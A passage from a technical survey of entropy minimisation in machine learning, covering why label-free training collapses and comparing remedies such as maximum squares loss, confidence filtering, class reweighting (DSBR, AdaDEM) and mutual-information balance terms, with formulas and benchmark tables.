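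The modified version processed each input twice, once as given and once with the two halves swapped, and subtracted the second score from the first. Any parameter change that raised both scores equally cancelled out, so this version had no shared direction. None of its 168 runs collapsed, even with 2,048 problems.

The subtraction also built in the fact that swapping the halves always reverses the correct answer. It strengthened a protective effect too, in which sharpening the model's answer to one problem makes it surer of its existing answers to others. Comparing the two versions therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the shared direction. To address this, Ding added one adjustable bias to the modified network, which restored the shared direction and left the protective effect almost unchanged. The network collapsed in 132 of 168 runs with a weak bias and in 335 of 336 with a strong one.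 This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause the collapse, at least in a network of this size.

### Where the predictions fail

The theory is less successful at predicting which networks will collapse. Ding measured each network's couplings and confidence before the label-free training and used them to forecast the outcome. For the most confident ordinary network, the predicted growth of the shared direction was 0.000, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

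Forecasts from a simulation fitted to each network were better at ranking the risk of collapse. Given one run that collapsed and one that didn't, the simulation assigned the higher risk to the one that collapsed 87% of the time. But it underestimated the risk overall. If a forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of collapse, the simulation was correct for 71% of the combinations of network and problem count, while always predicting collapse would have been correct for 73%.

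Part of the error arises because the couplings change during training. In one modified network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in the first pass through the data. The couplings of the ordinary networks changed much less, so the 17 unexpected collapses need another explanation. Ding suggests that networks have shared directions besides the one that favours a single answer, and that small sets of problems can start with uneven answers. For the same reason, a balance term may not fully solve the problem.

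Ding did not test a pretrained language model, but some earlier results fit the theory. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the easiest third of DAPO, selected either by how often the model was right or by how often its answers agreed with each other. That third contained about 5,800 problems, more than ten times the size at which He and colleagues saw their smaller model collapse. Training remained stable for three passes, although it should have failed if size alone mattered. Under the theory, large sets can be safe when the model is already confident on most of the problems.

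The same reasoning may explain some differences between models. He et al. found that the share of correct rewards for Qwen2.5-1.5B dropped to nearly zero by step 200. A version already trained on a stronger model's worked solutions began with lower token entropy, and its share stayed above 80% throughout. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and further training on example responses before the label-free stage only delayed the failure. But low token entropy doesn't guarantee confident answers, so these comparisons are an indirect test of a theory about answers.

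Ding also chose the coupling of 0.1 in the worked example rather than measuring it in a language model. Halving the coupling would raise the predicted threshold from 506 problems to about 2,000, and doubling it would lower the threshold to about 126. The agreement between the predicted 506 and the range of 128 to 512 that He and colleagues found is therefore no evidence for the theory. Testing the theory would require measuring the coupling in a pretrained model before training and then checking whether the predicted threshold was right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when label-free training works as unsettled.

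## Remedies that change how much each example counts

Several remedies for reward collapse and easy-class bias keep the model's own predictions as the training signal but change how much each example affects the model's updates. The maximum squares loss reduces the relative weight of confident predictions and AdaDEM increases it, yet both have improved on plain entropy minimisation.

### Less weight for confident examples

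The maximum squares loss, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2019, replaces the entropy with the negative sum of the squared probabilities:

L = −(1/2N) Σₙ Σₖ p(k|n)²

Here p(k|n) is the probability of class k for pixel n, and N is the number of pixels. Like entropy, this loss is lowest when every pixel has all its probability on one class, so the constant answer is still a perfect solution. With two classes, the push from one pixel on its leading logit is:

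push = (2p − 1)·p(1 − p)

Ding's formula for majority voting with three responses is identical. The push peaks at about 79% confidence and fades to zero near certainty, so reward collapse remains. It fades more steeply than with entropy.

| Top probability | Push from entropy | Push from maximum squares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.097 | 0.048 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.222 | 0.096 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.198 | 0.072 | 0.36 |
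| 0.99 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.21 |
| 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.14 |

A larger weight on the whole loss can make up for a push that is smaller everywhere, so the fall in the ratio matters more than its size. (Chen and colleagues' own two-class formula leaves out the factor of ½, which doubles every figure in the third column.)

In the earlier example of a thousand road pixels at 99% and a hundred other pixels at 80%, the road pixels' combined push was about twice that of the others under entropy. Under maximum squares the totals are almost equal, at 9.7 and 9.6. The loss helps less when the easy class is only moderately confident. In the shared-bias example, where easy cats scored +1.5 and hard dogs −0.5, each cat pushes 1.9 times as hard as each dog under entropy and 1.6 times as hard under maximum squares. The bias still moves towards "cat", but the dogs offset a larger share of the cats' push.

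The table shows part of Chen and colleagues' street-scene results for a ResNet-101 network. The measure is intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the area that either covers.

| Class | Before adaptation | Entropy | Maximum squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 71.4% | 84.2% | 88.1% |
| Car | 67.4% | 78.7% | 84.1% |
| Pavement | 15.3% | 34.4% | 27.7% |
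| Bus | 5.6% | 29.9% | 43.1% |
| Rider | 27.1% | 24.0% | 28.6% |
| Bicycle | 33.8% | 31.4% | 34.2% |
| Train | 7.7% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Average of 19 classes | 36.9% | 42.2% | 44.3% |

Maximum squares did better than entropy on 14 of the 19 classes, and left two classes worse than before adaptation, compared with six for entropy. This would be expected if maximum squares stopped easy classes from dominating, but buses alone account for a third of its average gain over entropy. With computer-generated images from another collection, SYNTHIA, maximum squares did worse than entropy on buses (32.1% against 36.2%), although its average over 16 classes was still higher (39.3% against 38.0%).

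Results for roads and cars also improved, even though the network already recognised them well. Chen and colleagues suggest that the loss also reduces the influence of easy pixels within each class, so the harder road pixels count for more. The overall weight of the loss doesn't seem to explain the gain. When they varied this weight from 0.02 to 0.5, the average stayed between 43.0% and 44.3%, always above the result for entropy.

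### Leaving out uncertain examples

EATA and SAR ignore the examples with the most uncertain predictions. Niu and colleagues reused EATA's filter in SAR, so both methods update on an example only if its entropy is below 0.4 × ln C, where C is the number of classes.

With 1,000 classes the entropy limit is 2.76, and some very uncertain predictions fall below it. If the model splits its probability evenly among 15 classes, the entropy is 2.71 and the example counts, although its top probability is only 7%. If the model puts 68% on one class and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999, the entropy is 2.84 and the example does not count.

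The filter removes the rejected examples' influence and leaves that of the others unchanged, so a photograph classified with 99.9% confidence still has very little effect. According to Ma and colleagues, EATA partly corrects this by giving more weight to the examples it keeps whose predictions are more certain.

Niu and colleagues measured the effect of the filter alone on severely corrupted photographs sorted by class. Average accuracy rose from 24.6% to 31.7% for a group-normalised ResNet-50 and from 47.6% to 53.1% for ViT-Base. Most of the gain came from a few corruptions on which plain entropy minimisation had failed. On one type of noise, the ResNet's accuracy rose from 3.2% to 34.5%.

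Other failures remained. The ResNet stayed at about 2% on fog, and its accuracy on zoom blur fell from 24.4% to 14.5%. ViT-Base improved only from 10.1% to 13.3% on snow. Adding SAR's second component, which looks for parameters where small changes barely raise the entropy, lifted the ResNet to 49.3% on fog. ViT-Base recovered on snow only when SAR could also reset the model.

Niu and colleagues filter out high-entropy examples because they often have large gradients. Nielen and colleagues agree that the filter works but explain it differently, because their experiments suggested that large gradients are a result of collapse. Entropy is highest near the decision boundary, and after a distribution shift, many examples there have crossed to the wrong side. Leaving them out stops the updates from pulling them deeper into the wrong class and helps the merged clusters separate. However, the excluded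 examples may also contain the most information about how the model has gone wrong.

This explanation fits the filter's partial success. If a shift has moved examples well past the boundary, the model classifies them confidently and the filter keeps them. Filtering also did not protect ETA, which is EATA without the penalty on parameter changes, in the runs of 7.5 million photographs.

### How one threshold favours easy classes

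A single confidence threshold can unbalance the training data even when the classes are equally common. Suppose a model correctly classifies 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs. Its confidence is spread evenly between 80% and 100% for the cats and between 50% and 100% for the dogs. A threshold of 95% then selects 250 cats and 100 dogs, so 71% of the selected examples are cats. Training on them makes the model more confident about cats, so more cats pass the threshold next time.

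Admitting the most confident quarter of each class would require a threshold of 95% for cats and 87.5% for dogs. Lower thresholds for hard classes restore the balance but may admit more of the wrong labels that thresholds are meant to exclude.

Chen and colleagues' network was also more confident about easy classes. They compare their loss with CBST, an earlier self-training method that gives each class its own threshold. CBST, tested on a different network from theirs, raised the result for bicycles from 12.0% to 45.1% and for trains from 7.7% to 17.7%, but slightly lowered the results for riders and motorcycles.

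FreeMatch, a semi-supervised method from 2023, adjusts the thresholds during training. It sets a general threshold equal to a running average of the model's confidence on all unlabelled examples. It also keeps a running average of the probability the model gives each class. The class with the highest average gets the general threshold, and the others get proportionally lower ones. If the general threshold is 90% and the average probability for dogs is 80% of the leading class's average, the threshold for dogs is 72%. All the thresholds are low early in training because the model's confidence is low.

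Ma and colleagues ran both FreeMatch and FixMatch, which uses one fixed threshold, as baselines for their own method.

| Data | Labels per class | FixMatch | FreeMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2 | 69.9% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25 | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 2 | 87.7% | 95.2% |
| EuroSAT | 4 | 96.2% | 96.4% |
| TissueMNIST (medical images) | 10 | 44.6% | 42.8% |
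| Semi-Aves (birds) | 15 to 53 | 68.2% | 67.0% |

Adaptive thresholds helped most where labels were scarcest and didn't help on the last two datasets. FreeMatch also has a term that encourages varied predictions, so the thresholds may not account for all of the improvement.

### Equal weight for each predicted class

A method can keep every example and weight each one by its predicted class. Chen and colleagues weighted the pixels within each image this way. If the network labels N꜀ of an image's N pixels as class c, each of those pixels gets a weight proportional to 1/(N꜀^α · N^(1−α)). Every pixel counts equally when α is 0, and every predicted class has the same total weight when α is 1.

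With α set to 0.2, a pixel from a class that covers a hundredth as much of the image as another counts about 2.5 times as much. This raised the average score from 44.3% to 45.2% with maximum squares and from 42.2% to 43.5% with entropy. The score for pavements, which had fallen under maximum squares, rose from 27.7% to 40.5%. A stronger correction helped less, and at α = 0.3 the benefit had almost gone. The pixel counts come from the network's own predictions, so a strong correction also magnifies the network's mistakes about rare classes.

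Nielen and colleagues equalise the classes completely in Distribution Shift Bias Reduction (DSBR), which they designed for medical images. Each example keeps its ordinary entropy loss, multiplied by:

weight = 1/(K · P̂(k))

K is the number of classes, and P̂(k) is the recent share of predictions going to the example's predicted class k. In the earlier example, a model labelled 70 of 100 photographs "cat" and 30 "dog", all at 60% confidence. The total push was 6.8 from the "cat" predictions and 2.9 from the "dog" predictions. Weighting each "cat" prediction by 0.71 and each "dog" prediction by 1.67 makes both totals 4.9. In the foggy photographs example, a thousand-class model gave 25.5% of its predictions to "geyser", so each "geyser" prediction would start with less than 1/200 of the normal weight.

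The weights depend on how many examples are predicted to be in each class, so they don't change until predictions cross the boundary. In the shared-bias example, half the photographs are labelled "cat" until b reaches 0.5, so every weight stays at 1 while the bias drifts. All the dogs then cross at once, and no "dog" prediction is left to receive extra weight. Real examples have a range of scores, so they don't all cross together. When the first few cross, the examples left in the shrinking class gain weight and can keep more from crossing.

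DSBR also gives all examples with the same predicted class the same weight, so the gradient still shrinks as predictions approach certainty. Its results therefore show how much balancing the classes can achieve without fixing reward collapse.

Nielen and colleagues tested it on four medical datasets, each covering several hospitals, scanners or tissue types. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, using convolutional networks (ResNets).

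| Collection | Unadapted | Tent | DSBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue from five hospitals | 87.4% | 87.9% | 96.5% |
| Tumours in four organs | 86.6% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| Mammograms | 59.4% | 58.8% | 62.7% |
| Brain scans | 42.9% | 44.3% | 44.0% |

Tent's breast-tissue average combines very different results. Tent fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, on many of the 20 pairs of hospitals, while DSBR collapsed on none. The breast-tissue collection accounts for more than half of DSBR's average gain, and it is the only one of the four with equal numbers in each class, which is the balance DSBR aims for. The average gain was smaller with transformers, at 2.6 percentage points instead of 4.2.

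DSBR raised ROC-AUC much less, by an average of only 0.2 points for both kinds of network. ROC-AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a healthy one, so it depends only on how the model ranks the images. For the breast-tissue ResNets it was already 97.0% before adaptation. Those models ranked the images well but often had the cut-off in the wrong place. Much of their gain on the earlier measure may therefore come from DSBR moving images back to the correct side of the cut-off. Nielen and colleagues attribute the weak ranking results to entropy minimisation itself, which also makes wrong predictions more confident.

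On ImageNet-C, a batch of 64 photographs can contain only a small fraction of the 1,000 classes, so DSBR needs a running average to estimate each class's share. Nielen and colleagues tried two decay rates. At 0.9 the average mostly covers the last ten batches, or 640 photographs, and at 0.99 it covers about 100 batches. The slower average also allows larger weights for rare classes. With a decay rate of 0.9, a class that appears once in a batch immediately gets an estimated share of at least 0.1/64, which limits its weight to 0.64. With 0.99, the limit is 6.4.

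| Stream | Network | Unadapted | Tent | DSBR, decay 0.9 | DSBR, decay 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | ResNet-50 | 31.4% | 32.2% | 48.8% | 49.7% |
| Shuffled | ViT-B/16 | 39.8% | 51.9% | 64.4% | 64.9% |
| 15 corruptions mixed | ViT-B/16 | 39.8% | 33.1% | 59.5% | 60.9% |
| Sorted by class | ResNet-50 | 31.4% | 30.3% | 38.2% | 46.8% |
| Sorted by class | ViT-B/16 | 39.8% | 53.0% | 42.2% | 56.2% |

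On the foggy photographs, the initial skew in the ResNet's predictions had disappeared after about 400 batches. DSBR also brought back classes that the network had almost stopped predicting. Of ten such classes, eight ended closer to their true frequency with DSBR than with Tent, one ended closer with Tent, and one was a tie.

DSBR's weakest result is for the transformer on photographs sorted by class, where it lost most of Tent's gain at the faster averaging rate. During a long run of dog photographs, a fast running average marks "dog" as overused, so DSBR reduces the weight of "dog" predictions even though most of them are correct.

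### Two adjustable parts

Ma and colleagues' first remedy, DEM*, adds a temperature to the rewarding part of the entropy and a weight to the penalty:

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ(τ) zᵢ + α log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

The temperature τ divides the logits before the softmax that produces pᵢ(τ), and α is the penalty weight. Setting both to 1 gives ordinary entropy. With two classes and α at 1, raising τ from 1 to 1.3 increases the push at 99% confidence from 0.045 to 0.079 and reduces the push at 60% from 0.097 to 0.053. Lowering τ to 0.8 instead reduces the push at 99% to 0.025 and increases it at 60% to 0.143. In both cases, the push still approaches zero as confidence approaches 100%.

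Ma and colleagues used labelled test images to search for the best values of DEM*'s two settings, τ and α. They therefore call DEM* an upper bound on what classical entropy minimisation can achieve, but the search covers only those settings, and other losses can do better. AdaDEM, their label-free method, beat DEM* in eight of the twelve main comparisons on corrupted photographs.

### What AdaDEM changes

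AdaDEM has no temperature or penalty weight. It divides each example's loss by a number δ and replaces the penalty with a running average:

L = −(1/δ) Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄ₖᵢ) zᵢ

Here k is the example's predicted class. The reward from the first part of the entropy is pᵢ(T + zᵢ + 1), as before, and δ is the sum of its absolute values over all classes. The running average p̄ₖ is a list of C probabilities that AdaDEM maintains for each predicted class:

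1. Every entry in every list starts at 1/C.
2. When a batch arrives, AdaDEM groups the examples by predicted class and averages the probabilities within each group.
3. It moves the list for each class in the batch a tenth of the way towards that average. Lists for absent classes stay the same.

Training treats δ and p̄ₖ as constants, so the push on logit i is:

push = [pᵢ(T + zᵢ + 1) − p̄ₖᵢ]/δ

In ordinary entropy minimisation, pᵢ takes the place of p̄ₖᵢ and there is no division.

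Ma and colleagues introduced δ to cure reward collapse, but it does little when there are only two classes, because it stays close to 1. The rewards from the first part are p + z·p(1 − p) for the leading class and one minus that for the other. δ is exactly 1 while both rewards are positive, which holds up to a confidence of about 78%. It rises to 1.2 near 92% and returns to 1 as the prediction becomes certain, so dividing the push by δ doesn't stop it from vanishing.

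Normalisation has a larger effect with 1,000 classes. If the remaining probability is spread evenly, δ is about 3.7 at 57% confidence, where the entropy push peaks, and 1.2 at 99%. Normalisation therefore reduces the ratio of the push at 57% to the push at 99% from 15 to about five. Confident examples gain relative influence, but their push still goes to zero as confidence approaches 100%.

The running average has a larger effect. The table gives the two-class push on the leading logit when predictions for that class average 70% or 90% confidence.

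| Top probability | Entropy | Normalisation only | AdaDEM, class average 70% | AdaDEM, class average 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.097 | 0.097 | −0.003 | −0.203 |
| 0.7 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.178 | −0.022 |
| 0.8 | 0.222 | 0.213 | 0.308 | 0.117 |
| 0.9 | 0.198 | 0.165 | 0.333 | 0.165 |
| 0.99 | 0.045 | 0.042 | 0.313 | 0.127 |
| 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.302 | 0.105 |

As an example nears certainty, its push approaches one minus the class average instead of zero, so it vanishes only if the whole class is nearly certain. An example whose confidence is well below that of others with the same label pushes its own top class down, which never happens under entropy minimisation. For instance, a dog that the model labels "cat" at 60%, when its "cat" predictions average 90%, now moves away from "cat". This counteracts the absorption of borderline examples by an easy class.

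The running average measures how confident the model is when it predicts a class, not how often it predicts that class, although Ma and colleagues describe it as an estimate of marginal entropy that counteracts dominant classes. If the model makes 70 "cat" and 30 "dog" predictions, all with 60% confidence, both classes have an average of 60%. The total pushes therefore remain 6.8 and 2.9, as under entropy minimisation, and a shared bias would still drift towards "cat".

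The same holds more generally, apart from the division by δ. Once the running average has caught up with the predictions for a class, the extra push on examples above it equals the reduction for those below, so the total for the class doesn't change. AdaDEM therefore moves influence from doubtful to confident examples within each predicted class, whereas DSBR moves it between classes.

The effect is much stronger before the average catches up. With 1,000 classes, every entry starts at 0.001, so the leading class has almost no penalty at first. Each list takes about seven updates to lose half its starting value, or about 7,000 of the 50,000 photographs in a run if the predictions are balanced. The starting value therefore affects a substantial part of the adaptation.

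### AdaDEM's results

Ma and colleagues tested each change separately on ImageNet-C, with the 15 corruptions either separate or in sequence.

| Method | ViT-B/16, separate | ViT-B/16, in sequence | ResNet50, separate | ResNet50, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Tent | 53.1% | 58.6% | 40.0% | 31.2% |
| DEM* | 56.0% | 64.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| Normalisation only | 54.0% | 59.3% | 43.7% | 37.5% |
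| Running average only | 58.1% | 62.4% | 44.4% | 37.5% |
| AdaDEM (both) | 61.5% | 63.2% | 44.8% | 37.7% |

When corruptions are tested separately, normalisation alone adds 0.9 percentage points to the transformer's accuracy, the running average alone adds 5.0, and the two together add 8.4. Much of the extra gain from combining them comes from defocus blur and altered contrast, two corruptions on which the running average alone did badly.

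AdaDEM's overall gain over Tent is also uneven. About two thirds of the improvement in average accuracy comes from two corruptions: frost, where Tent failed with 9.6% and AdaDEM reached 66.0%, and zoom blur, where Tent did poorly with 34.2% and AdaDEM reached 63.3%. On most other corruptions, AdaDEM gained a few points.

Tent scored 53.1% and AdaDEM 61.5%, each at its own best learning rate. At Tent's best rate, AdaDEM scored 57.2%, so about half its gain depends on being able to use a higher learning rate. Plain entropy minimisation was slightly better than AdaDEM at the smallest rates. AdaDEM adds no settings to tune, but finding the best learning rate still normally takes labelled data.

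On snow, accuracy fell from 24.6% before adaptation to 2.0% with AdaDEM and 3.8% with Tent. Those runs used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the parameters in proportion to the latest gradient. With another optimiser, AdaDEM reached 63.8% on snow and Tent 10.2%. Ma and colleagues call this optimiser Adam in their main text but describe it in their appendix as SGD with momentum, which also uses earlier gradients.

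In either case, the same loss led to near-total failure with one optimiser and a large improvement with another. AdaDEM makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out. If every photograph gets the same fully confident answer, the average confidence for that class also becomes one, and the push is zero again.

With the second optimiser, AdaDEM averaged 66.2% over all 15 corruptions, compared with 52.7% for Tent. ETA, which selects examples and weights them by certainty, averaged 65.1% without AdaDEM and 66.8% with it. Adding AdaDEM to DeYO, which also selects examples, did not change the average. So selection and AdaDEM seem to correct much of the same problem.

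Ma and colleagues also tried AdaDEM in semi-supervised learning, where labels help prevent collapse. Replacing plain entropy with AdaDEM raised average accuracy from 72.6% to 75.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 76.5% to 83.7% on EuroSAT. Adding it to FreeMatch, which already treats classes differently, raised accuracy by between 0.1 and 2.3 points on six datasets.

### Why opposite changes can both help

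Maximum squares and AdaDEM shift weight in opposite directions, but both improved the same street-scene task. Maximum squares raised the average from 42.2% to 44.3% in Chen and colleagues' tests, and AdaDEM raised it from 41.6% to 42.7% in Ma and colleagues' tests. Both losses improved results for cars, buses, fences and bicycles and worsened them for pavements. The difference between test-time adaptation and training with some labels therefore can't fully explain why opposite shifts both help.

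In Ma and colleagues' search for DEM* settings, the best settings for ViT-B/16 on corruptions in sequence were a temperature of 0.8 and an ordinary penalty. These settings shift weight towards uncertain examples, as maximum squares does, and accuracy rose from 58.6% to 64.1%. AdaDEM, which shifts weight the other way, reached 63.2% on the same task.

One possible explanation is that maximum squares weakens classes whose examples are mostly near certainty, such as road, relative to harder classes such as rider, whereas AdaDEM works within each predicted class. Its running average compares a pixel only with others that have the same predicted label, so it mainly strengthens the surest "rider" pixels relative to the doubtful ones. A hard class can benefit both from having more influence overall and from having that influence come from its most reliable examples.

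Both changes can also make an easy class absorb a hard one more slowly. Maximum squares reduces the pull from the easy class's many confident examples, and AdaDEM can reverse the pull from borderline examples newly assigned to that class.

Changing the loss also changes the effective size of each step, which may explain part of the gains. This probably matters more for AdaDEM, whose lead halved at Tent's best learning rate, than for maximum squares, which stayed ahead over a wide range of weights.

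The DSBR results suggest that the exact relation between confidence and push is not the main thing to correct. Nielen and colleagues left that relation unchanged within each predicted class and equalised only the classes' total weights. On shuffled photographs, this raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 51.9% to 64.9%, about as large a gain as AdaDEM's best.

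## Remedies that reward using all classes

A balance term rewards the model for using all the classes, so predicting the same class for every example is no longer a perfect solution. Reweighting the examples does not rule out that solution.

### Firm but fair

Bridle, Heading and MacKay derived a balance term in *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'* (1991), 13 years before Grandvalet and Bengio's paper. They wanted to train a classifier without labels, and reasoned that its predictions should keep as much information about the inputs as possible. The mutual information between input and predicted class measures this by comparing each prediction with the average prediction:

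I = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ p(k|x) log[p(k|x) / p̄(k)]

If every input gets the same prediction, each ratio is one and its logarithm is zero, so the predictions carry no information about the inputs. In general, the logarithm of the ratio is log p(k|x) − log p̄(k), which splits the formula into two sums. The sum with log p(k|x) is minus the prediction entropy. In the other sum, averaging over the inputs turns p(k|x) into p̄(k), which leaves the marginal entropy:

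I = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Bridle and colleagues describe this criterion as "firm but fair". Low prediction entropy makes each prediction firm, and high marginal entropy divides the inputs fairly among the classes. The table applies it to two photographs of cats and two of dogs, giving the probability of "cat" for each.

| Predictions | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Marginal entropy | Prediction entropy | Mutual information |
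|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| All "cat" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right and confident | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Evenly split but wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Right but hesitant | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.688 | 0.484 | 0.204 |

The undecided model scores zero because its predictions aren't confident, and the constant model scores zero because it uses only one class. A model that predicts confidently and assigns half the inputs to each class gets the maximum score for two classes, which is log 2, or about 0.693.

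### How the balance term changes the push

As before, let a photograph's score s be its "cat" logit minus its "dog" logit. Let s̄ be the score that corresponds to the average probability of "cat", which is log[p̄/(1 − p̄)]. Each photograph's push towards "cat" is then:

push = p(1 − p)(s − s̄)

Entropy minimisation has the same formula with s̄ set to zero. With the balance term, a photograph pushes the model towards "cat" only if its probability of "cat" is above the average. If the average is 80%, a photograph at 60% pushes the model towards "dog" with a strength of 0.235, even though the model labels it "cat".

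Adding the balance term reverses the drift in the shared-bias example, where easy cats scored +1.5, hard dogs scored −0.5 and the bias rose under entropy minimisation. Each cat now pushes the bias up by 0.165 and each dog pushes it down by 0.210. The bias falls and settles where the scores are +1 and −1, with every photograph still classified correctly.

The gradient still contains the factor p(1 − p), so it still shrinks as predictions approach certainty. If all the predictions are identical, s equals s̄ for every photograph and the gradient is zero. A balance term is therefore better at preventing constant-answer collapse than at reversing it.

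### Every even split scores the same

In the table, the wrong split puts one cat and one dog in each class, which is no better than guessing. It still gets the same maximum score as the correct split, but the hesitant model that classifies all four photographs correctly scores much lower.

There are sixteen ways to assign four photographs to two classes with full confidence, and all of them minimise entropy. The balance term removes the ten that are not even splits, but only one of the remaining six is correct. With 100 photographs, there are about 10²⁹ even splits.

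Bridle and colleagues themselves warned that any completely confident division into groups of similar size is a global maximum of the objective, whether or not the groups are natural classes. They expected simple models to do better than complex ones, because a simple model can't draw boundaries contorted enough to produce most of the arbitrary splits. But even a simple model can find classes where none exist. When they trained a ten-class classifier on 30 points drawn from a single round cloud, it divided the cloud into regions with roughly equal numbers of points.

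### A penalty on complex boundaries

Gomes, Krause and Perona (2010) added a preference for simple solutions in *Discriminative Clustering by Regularized Information Maximization*. Their classifier computes each logit from a list of weights, and they subtract a penalty from the mutual information:

F = H(Y) − H(Y|X) − λ Σₖ ‖wₖ‖²

Here ‖wₖ‖² is the sum of the squared weights for class k. The classifier needs large weights to be confident about points close to a boundary, because its logits must change a lot over a short distance. If the boundary runs through a wide gap, small weights are enough. The penalty therefore favours boundaries in wide gaps, which are more likely to separate natural groups.

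One experiment compared three criteria on points that formed three clusters. Minimising prediction entropy alone removed classes, because removing a boundary also removes the uncertain predictions near it. Maximising mutual information alone split the data into too many classes. The maximum mutual information with K classes is log K, so using more classes can raise it, and with enough classes the best solution gives every point its own class. With a penalty on large weights as well, the classifier started with 50 available classes and ended with points in only three. An unused class has weights near zero, so it adds almost nothing to the penalty.

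The number of classes still depends on λ, and larger values usually leave fewer. On 1,400 photographs of faces, motorbikes, aeroplanes and T-shirts, the groups matched the true categories best when λ produced four groups. Without the true categories to compare against, a user would have to choose λ some other way.

*Discriminative Entropy Clustering and its Relation to K-means and SVM* (Zhang and Boykov, 2023) proves that a very small weight penalty makes a linear classifier choose the even split with the widest gap. It also explains that this guarantee means less for a deep network, because the last layer may separate two groups of features with a straight boundary and a wide gap, but a flexible enough network can move any photographs into either group. Training therefore also has to restrict how the network turns inputs into features.

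### Stable predictions under small changes

Hu, Miyato and colleagues (2017) imposed such a restriction in *Learning Discrete Representations via Information Maximizing Self-Augmented Training*. Their method, IMSAT, changes each input slightly and penalises the network if its prediction changes. The loss is:

L = R − λ[H(Y) − H(Y|X)]

R is the cross-entropy between the predictions for the original input and the altered one, with the first prediction treated as fixed in training. An arbitrary split places many similar inputs in different classes, so small changes often move an input across a boundary, which makes R high. Penalising R pushes the boundaries into regions with few inputs, as the cluster assumption requires.

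The experiments tested random changes to the input and virtual adversarial training (VAT), which looks for the small change that alters the prediction most. The table compares both with a deep network that has only a weight penalty. Accuracy is the share of inputs classified correctly when each discovered group is matched to a different true class in the way that maximises this share.

| Data | Weight penalty only | Random changes | VAT |
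|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 58.5% | 89.6% | 98.4% |
| House numbers | 26.8% | 35.9% | 57.3% |
| Characters from four alphabets | 5.8% | 16.4% | 24.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40.3% | 45.5% | 45.6% |
| STL (photographs) | 92.5% | 92.8% | 94.1% |
| Newsgroup messages | 25.1% | 24.4% | 31.1% |

All three versions encourage the network to use every class equally, so differences in balance are unlikely to explain the gains. On STL, the weight penalty was almost enough by itself. The STL photographs come from ImageNet, and the inputs were features from a network already trained on ImageNet, so the classes were probably well separated from the start. On newsgroup messages, a linear classifier with a weight penalty reached 50.9%, well ahead of every deep network, which supports the 1991 preference for simple models.

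Choosing which changes the network should ignore adds knowledge about the task. On the handwritten characters, penalising sensitivity to slight rotation, stretching and shifting raised accuracy from 24.0% to 45.1%, and combining this penalty with VAT raised it to 70.0%. But Hu and colleagues had enlarged this dataset by applying the same kinds of distortion to each character 20 times. The penalty therefore trained the network to group these artificial copies, and the gain would probably be smaller on naturally varied handwriting.

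### A pretrained, frozen classifier

When a model has already learned the classes from labelled data, it doesn't have to discover them. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020) use this in SHOT, the method they present in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* SHOT adapts a classifier to a new kind of image without access to the original training images:

1. It trains a network on the labelled source images.
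2. It freezes the final classifier, which holds the boundaries between classes.
3. It adjusts the layers that compute features, so as to lower the prediction entropy and raise the marginal entropy on the new images.
4. It also computes an average feature for each class on the new images, gives each image the label of the nearest average, and trains on these pseudo-labels.

A network trained from scratch can assign any group to any class. But SHOT starts with most cat images closer to the "cat" region than to others, and the frozen classifier keeps that region in place.

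Liang and colleagues tested the parts separately on three collections. Office has 31 classes of office objects, Office-Home has 65 classes of household objects in four visual styles, and VisDA-C has 12 classes and requires adapting from computer-generated images to photographs.

| Method | Office | Office-Home | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 79.3% | 60.2% | 46.6% |
| Entropy only | 83.5% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
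| Entropy and balance term | 87.3% | 70.5% | 80.4% |
| Entropy, balance term and pseudo-labels | 88.6% | 71.8% | 82.9% |

Minimising entropy alone reduced accuracy on Office-Home by 4.7 percentage points, and adding the balance term raised it by 15.0. The gain was smallest on Office, where entropy alone already worked fairly well.

The average for VisDA-C combines very different results across classes. With entropy and the balance term, accuracy rose from 6.3% to 93.5% on knives and from 8.0% to 51.1% on lorries, but fell from 67.6% to 50.7% on cars. Pressure to use every class may have moved some cars into other classes. But there are no per-class results for entropy alone, so the balance term may not be the cause.

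Freezing the classifier doesn't prevent wrong assignments. Liang and colleagues give the example of an image from the second of five classes with predicted probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Making this prediction more confident can move the image into the first class, and the balance term won't prevent that if both classes have their share of images. The pseudo-labels are meant to correct such errors, because they depend on where the image lies among the other new images.

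### Counting distinct predictions with the nuclear norm

Batch nuclear-norm maximisation uses a single number to reward predictions that are both confident and varied. In *Towards Discriminability and Diversity*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2020) write a batch of predictions as a matrix A, with one row per input and one column per class.

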